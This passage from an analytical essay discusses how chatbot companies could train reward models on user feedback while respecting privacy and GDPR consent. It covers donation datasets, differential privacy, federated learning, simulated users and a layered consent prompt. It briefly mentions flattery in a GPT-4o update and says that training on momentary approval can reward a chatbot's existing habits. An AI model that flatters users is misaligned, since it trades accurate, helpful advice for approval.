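If statistics can't make up for the users missing from the data, a company can recruit some of them. The largest public precedent is WildChat, the collection of conversations that Peng and colleagues used for their reward model. *WildChat* (2024) reports that visitors could use the free chatbot only after accepting an agreement on the collection, use and sharing of their data and then confirming a second message. The first release had about a million conversations, and a later one has 4.8 million.

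The consent was unusually clear, but the sample is odd. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that a free chatbot without a login may have attracted people on low incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, or people testing its limits. A few users or programs can also dominate such a collection. In a sample of 26,958 conversations from the larger release, *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) found that two highly specific groups of transcripts made up 22% of the total. One of them, nicknamed "Blockman", probably accounts for more than 200,000 conversations in the full collection. A reward model trained on the full collection would therefore give a lot of weight to the preferences of very few people.

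WildChat also holds little history for each user, an average of fewer than two conversations based on the figures in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026). For the same paper, 300 people used their GDPR right of access to obtain their ChatGPT histories and donated them, providing more than 400 conversations per person. Donors could also include the list of replies they had rated. A history this long would give a developer the context to interpret the woman's anger, but a leak would expose far more about her.

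Other projects have tried to give contributors more control. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes a browser extension that records a person's chats with several models. A banner shows that it is recording and has a button to pause it. Conversations stay on the user's computer for 24 hours, so the user can rate or delete them before they go to a public dataset. Half of the ten people who tried the extension used its window to rate or delete some of their chats.

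The ShareLM collection held more than 2.3 million conversations in 2024, but most came from existing datasets such as WildChat, and the extension had few users. The extension also asks people to leave out identifying and sensitive content. That is sensible for a public dataset, but the collection would therefore contain little about panic attacks. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also warn that deleting data after a version is released has limited effect, because somebody has probably saved a copy.

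For sensitive chats, a closed panel of paid volunteers is a better model. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) studied health conversations from a panel of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who donated 202,590 conversations in all. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which uses the same panel, says that software on participants' devices removed names and contact details before the upload. Participants could withdraw, and the researchers promised never to publish the raw conversations. The panel is not representative of the four countries, but it shows that people will give researchers their health chats for a stated purpose.

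Removing the link between people and their data protects them from being identified, but it also prevents them from withdrawing the data later. The consent form in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) told participants that the researchers could not delete a donated history on request because they kept no such link. A chatbot company that relied on consent under the GDPR would do better to keep the link in a separate, locked file, since a long history is rarely anonymous even without it.

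People whom a chatbot has harmed are the hardest to recruit. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) sought logs from people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, and obtained usable ones from 19. Logs from 19 people are enough to show what can go wrong in a conversation but far too few to train a reward model. A company could reach many more people than an academic survey can. At the $20 that the Character.AI users received, 10,000 logs would cost $200,000, a small sum for a large developer. The company would have to make sure that the payment did not push people who needed the money into sharing chats they would rather keep private.

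### Differential privacy and federated learning

A company could also try to make training reveal less about each person. Differential privacy adds carefully measured randomness so that the result would be almost the same without any one record. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in a single record, such as the woman's complaint, and let $M$ be the training process. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every possible set of results $E$,

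$$P(M(D) \in E) \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P(M(D') \in E) + \delta.$$

$\varepsilon$ limits the privacy loss, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. Suppose $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta = 0$, and a result has a 10% chance without a user's complaint. With the complaint, the chance can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as high, or about 27%, so someone who sees the result learns little about whether she complained. At $\varepsilon = 16$, that factor is almost nine million, and the formal guarantee means very little.

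This protection used to make models much less accurate and training much slower. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, applied the standard method, which adds noise to every parameter, to a small model. Even with $\varepsilon$ at 16, the model ranked the reply people preferred above the other only 55% of the time, compared with 64% after ordinary training and 50% by chance. Training also took six times as long.

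PrivDPO hides only which of two replies a person preferred. Suppose a preference would push the model towards the chosen reply by 0.5 in ordinary training. At $\varepsilon = 1$, PrivDPO instead pushes the model by 1.08, towards the chosen reply with a probability of 73% and towards the rejected one otherwise. The average push is still 0.5, so the errors cancel out over many examples, but nobody can tell for certain from one push what one person chose. The model trained this way ranked 63.6% of the pairs correctly, against 64.8% without any protection.

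That result is impressive, but Jiang and colleagues assume that the prompt and the replies are not sensitive. This is reasonable when paid workers compare summaries of public posts. In the woman's chat, the prompt describes the panic attacks that led her to ask for advice, and PrivDPO would conceal only that she disliked the advice.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, argue that a user's whole record needs protection. Their example is a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco area who asks about treatment for early-onset Parkinson's disease. The message doesn't include a name, but few people fit the description. Cho and Sun add randomness to protect these records only when they train the reward model. The chatbot then writes several replies as usual, and the protected reward model picks the best.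 This step causes no further loss of privacy because it doesn't use the original chats. In an experiment with a small Google model, their method did better at every privacy level tested than earlier methods that protected the same information.

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the model. The guarantee covers each record separately, so someone who complained in ten conversations would have much weaker protection overall. The method can also conflict with the aim of learning from vulnerable people, because the added noise tends to hide patterns that appear in only a handful of users' records.

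*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses differential privacy to generate artificial preferences from real ones. Developers can then reuse the artificial data for any number of models without further loss of privacy.

In federated learning, the company sends a copy of the model to each user's device, which trains it on the data stored there and returns only the changes to the parameters. The company averages these changes and sends out an improved model. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) applies this method to reward models. Participants train a shared reward model without pooling their preferences, and each then adjusts a personal copy to their own taste. The parameter changes can still reveal something about the data used to produce them, so developers often combine federated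 learning with another privacy technique.

Federated learning would help most with a chatbot that runs on the user's own phone. ChatGPT and Claude run on their companies' servers, which receive every message to answer it, so there is less to gain from keeping the training data on users' devices.

Neither technique replaces consent, because the company still trains on what the woman wrote. Both count as strong safeguards in the balancing test and could help a trained model pass the EDPB's tests for anonymity, but they do not provide an exception to the ban on processing health data.

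### Summaries and simulated users

When a developer only needs to know what is going wrong, software can analyse the chats without a person reading through them. In the Character.AI study, a language model on the researchers' own server summarised each donated session, and another model grouped the sessions by topic. Three people checked a sample of the summaries and judged 97% of them accurate. Where people confided most, 60.8% of the material concerned emotional distress and 18% concerned suicidal thoughts.

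A chatbot company could run the same process on its own logs and show its staff only topics that many users share. It might learn that complaints about being told to "see a doctor" come mostly from people who had already seen one. Staff could then write test conversations in which the user has already seen a doctor, and correct the chatbot's instructions without turning the complaints into rewards. The software would still read health data to produce the summaries, so the company would need an exception for that step. Staff might also miss a rare but serious failure because it fell below the minimum group size.

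Developers can then use simulated users to test for the failure thousands of times without putting anyone at risk. For example, a developer can have a language model play a nurse who has seen two doctors, then check whether the chatbot remembers that detail. But simulated users are poor at revealing faults that developers don't already know about, because they react the way their designers expect people to. They are more useful for testing known faults.

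### What a chatbot would stop learning

The 28% is only the share of people who disliked the reply, though the worked example treats it as what the company wants to know. If the blunt reply was sound advice, a reward model that underestimates their annoyance may do less damage than an accurate one, because it penalizes the advice less and so makes training less likely to soften or remove it. Correcting for consent bias measures approval more accurately, but approval may still be a bad guide to whether a reply helped.

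Losing distressed users' reactions matters when they notice something that nobody else can. A calm tester might see nothing wrong with a stock phrase that someone in a panic finds dismissive. If such users are missing from the data, the chatbot could keep improving for programmers but not for frightened people, and a rise in average satisfaction would hide the difference.

Training less on users' momentary approval may reduce flattery of the kind seen in the GPT-4o update, but any improvement has to come from what the company uses in place of the missing reactions. The people who still opt in may be those who like the chatbot most, and their reactions would then reward its existing habits even more strongly.

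A panel has an advantage over live chats here because researchers can ask its members what they meant, as *ThoughtTrace* (2026) did when it recruited paid participants to study what people think while they use chatbots. Researchers can also follow up later. A month after her panic attack, the woman could report whether she saw the doctor and whether it helped. One such answer may be more useful than hundreds of unexplained angry messages.

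Requiring opt-in for all chat training would deprive developers of many harmless corrections while giving users little extra protection. Developers would probably lose much less if opt-in were required only for sensitive conversations, provided they paid for a panel and tested their chatbots with the people missing from the training data. If they trained only on data from the remaining users, vulnerable users would have more privacy but a worse chatbot.

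### A consent prompt in layers

A consent prompt should keep the service, safety monitoring and training apart, because a user may want the first two without the third. It might read as follows, with the first three parts at sign-up and the fourth some days after a sensitive conversation:

1. "To answer you, our software reads what you write, including anything about your health. [I agree]"
2. "Software also checks chats for signs of suicide or self-harm and may show you a helpline. We don't train models on these checks unless you agree to it separately."
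3. "May we train our models on your everyday chats, including your corrections and complaints? Our staff and contractors may read some of them. We will leave out conversations about your health. [Yes] [No]"
4. "One of your recent conversations may be sensitive. May we use it, including what it says about your health and how you reacted to our replies, to train our models? [Show me the conversation] [Yes, this one] [No]"

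The first part asks for agreement because the GDPR bans processing health data, and carrying out a contract is not one of the exceptions. The company may therefore need explicit consent even to reply to the woman, though no authority has settled this for chatbots. Since the chatbot can't reply without processing her message, the company can fairly make the service depend on this agreement, but it could not do the same with the third or fourth part.

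The second part provides information, with no setting to change. Whether users should be able to turn the banner off is a separate safety question, and mixing it with training would make both harder to understand.

In the third and fourth parts, the two answer buttons should be the same size, with neither preselected, and silence should count as a refusal. Before the user answers, the company should also tell her on the screen that she can withdraw consent later but that it can't remove her chat from a model it has already trained. The CNIL suggests a delay before training, and that delay should be longer than ShareLM's 24 hours.

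The fourth part needs the most care. The notification should not mention panic attacks, because someone else may see her phone. The company should ask rarely, perhaps once a month at most, or people will start clicking just to dismiss the question. If the conversation is about somebody else, as with Tom's diagnosis, the company should not ask at all.

Software that decides when to ask must first detect that a conversation was sensitive, which is itself a use of health data. The company could avoid this by putting a "share this conversation" button in every chat, but fewer people would respond, and they would be an even more unusual group. If the company does use a detector, it should delete the flag once the user has answered or ignored the question, so that a refusal does not leave a record that the user had something to hide.
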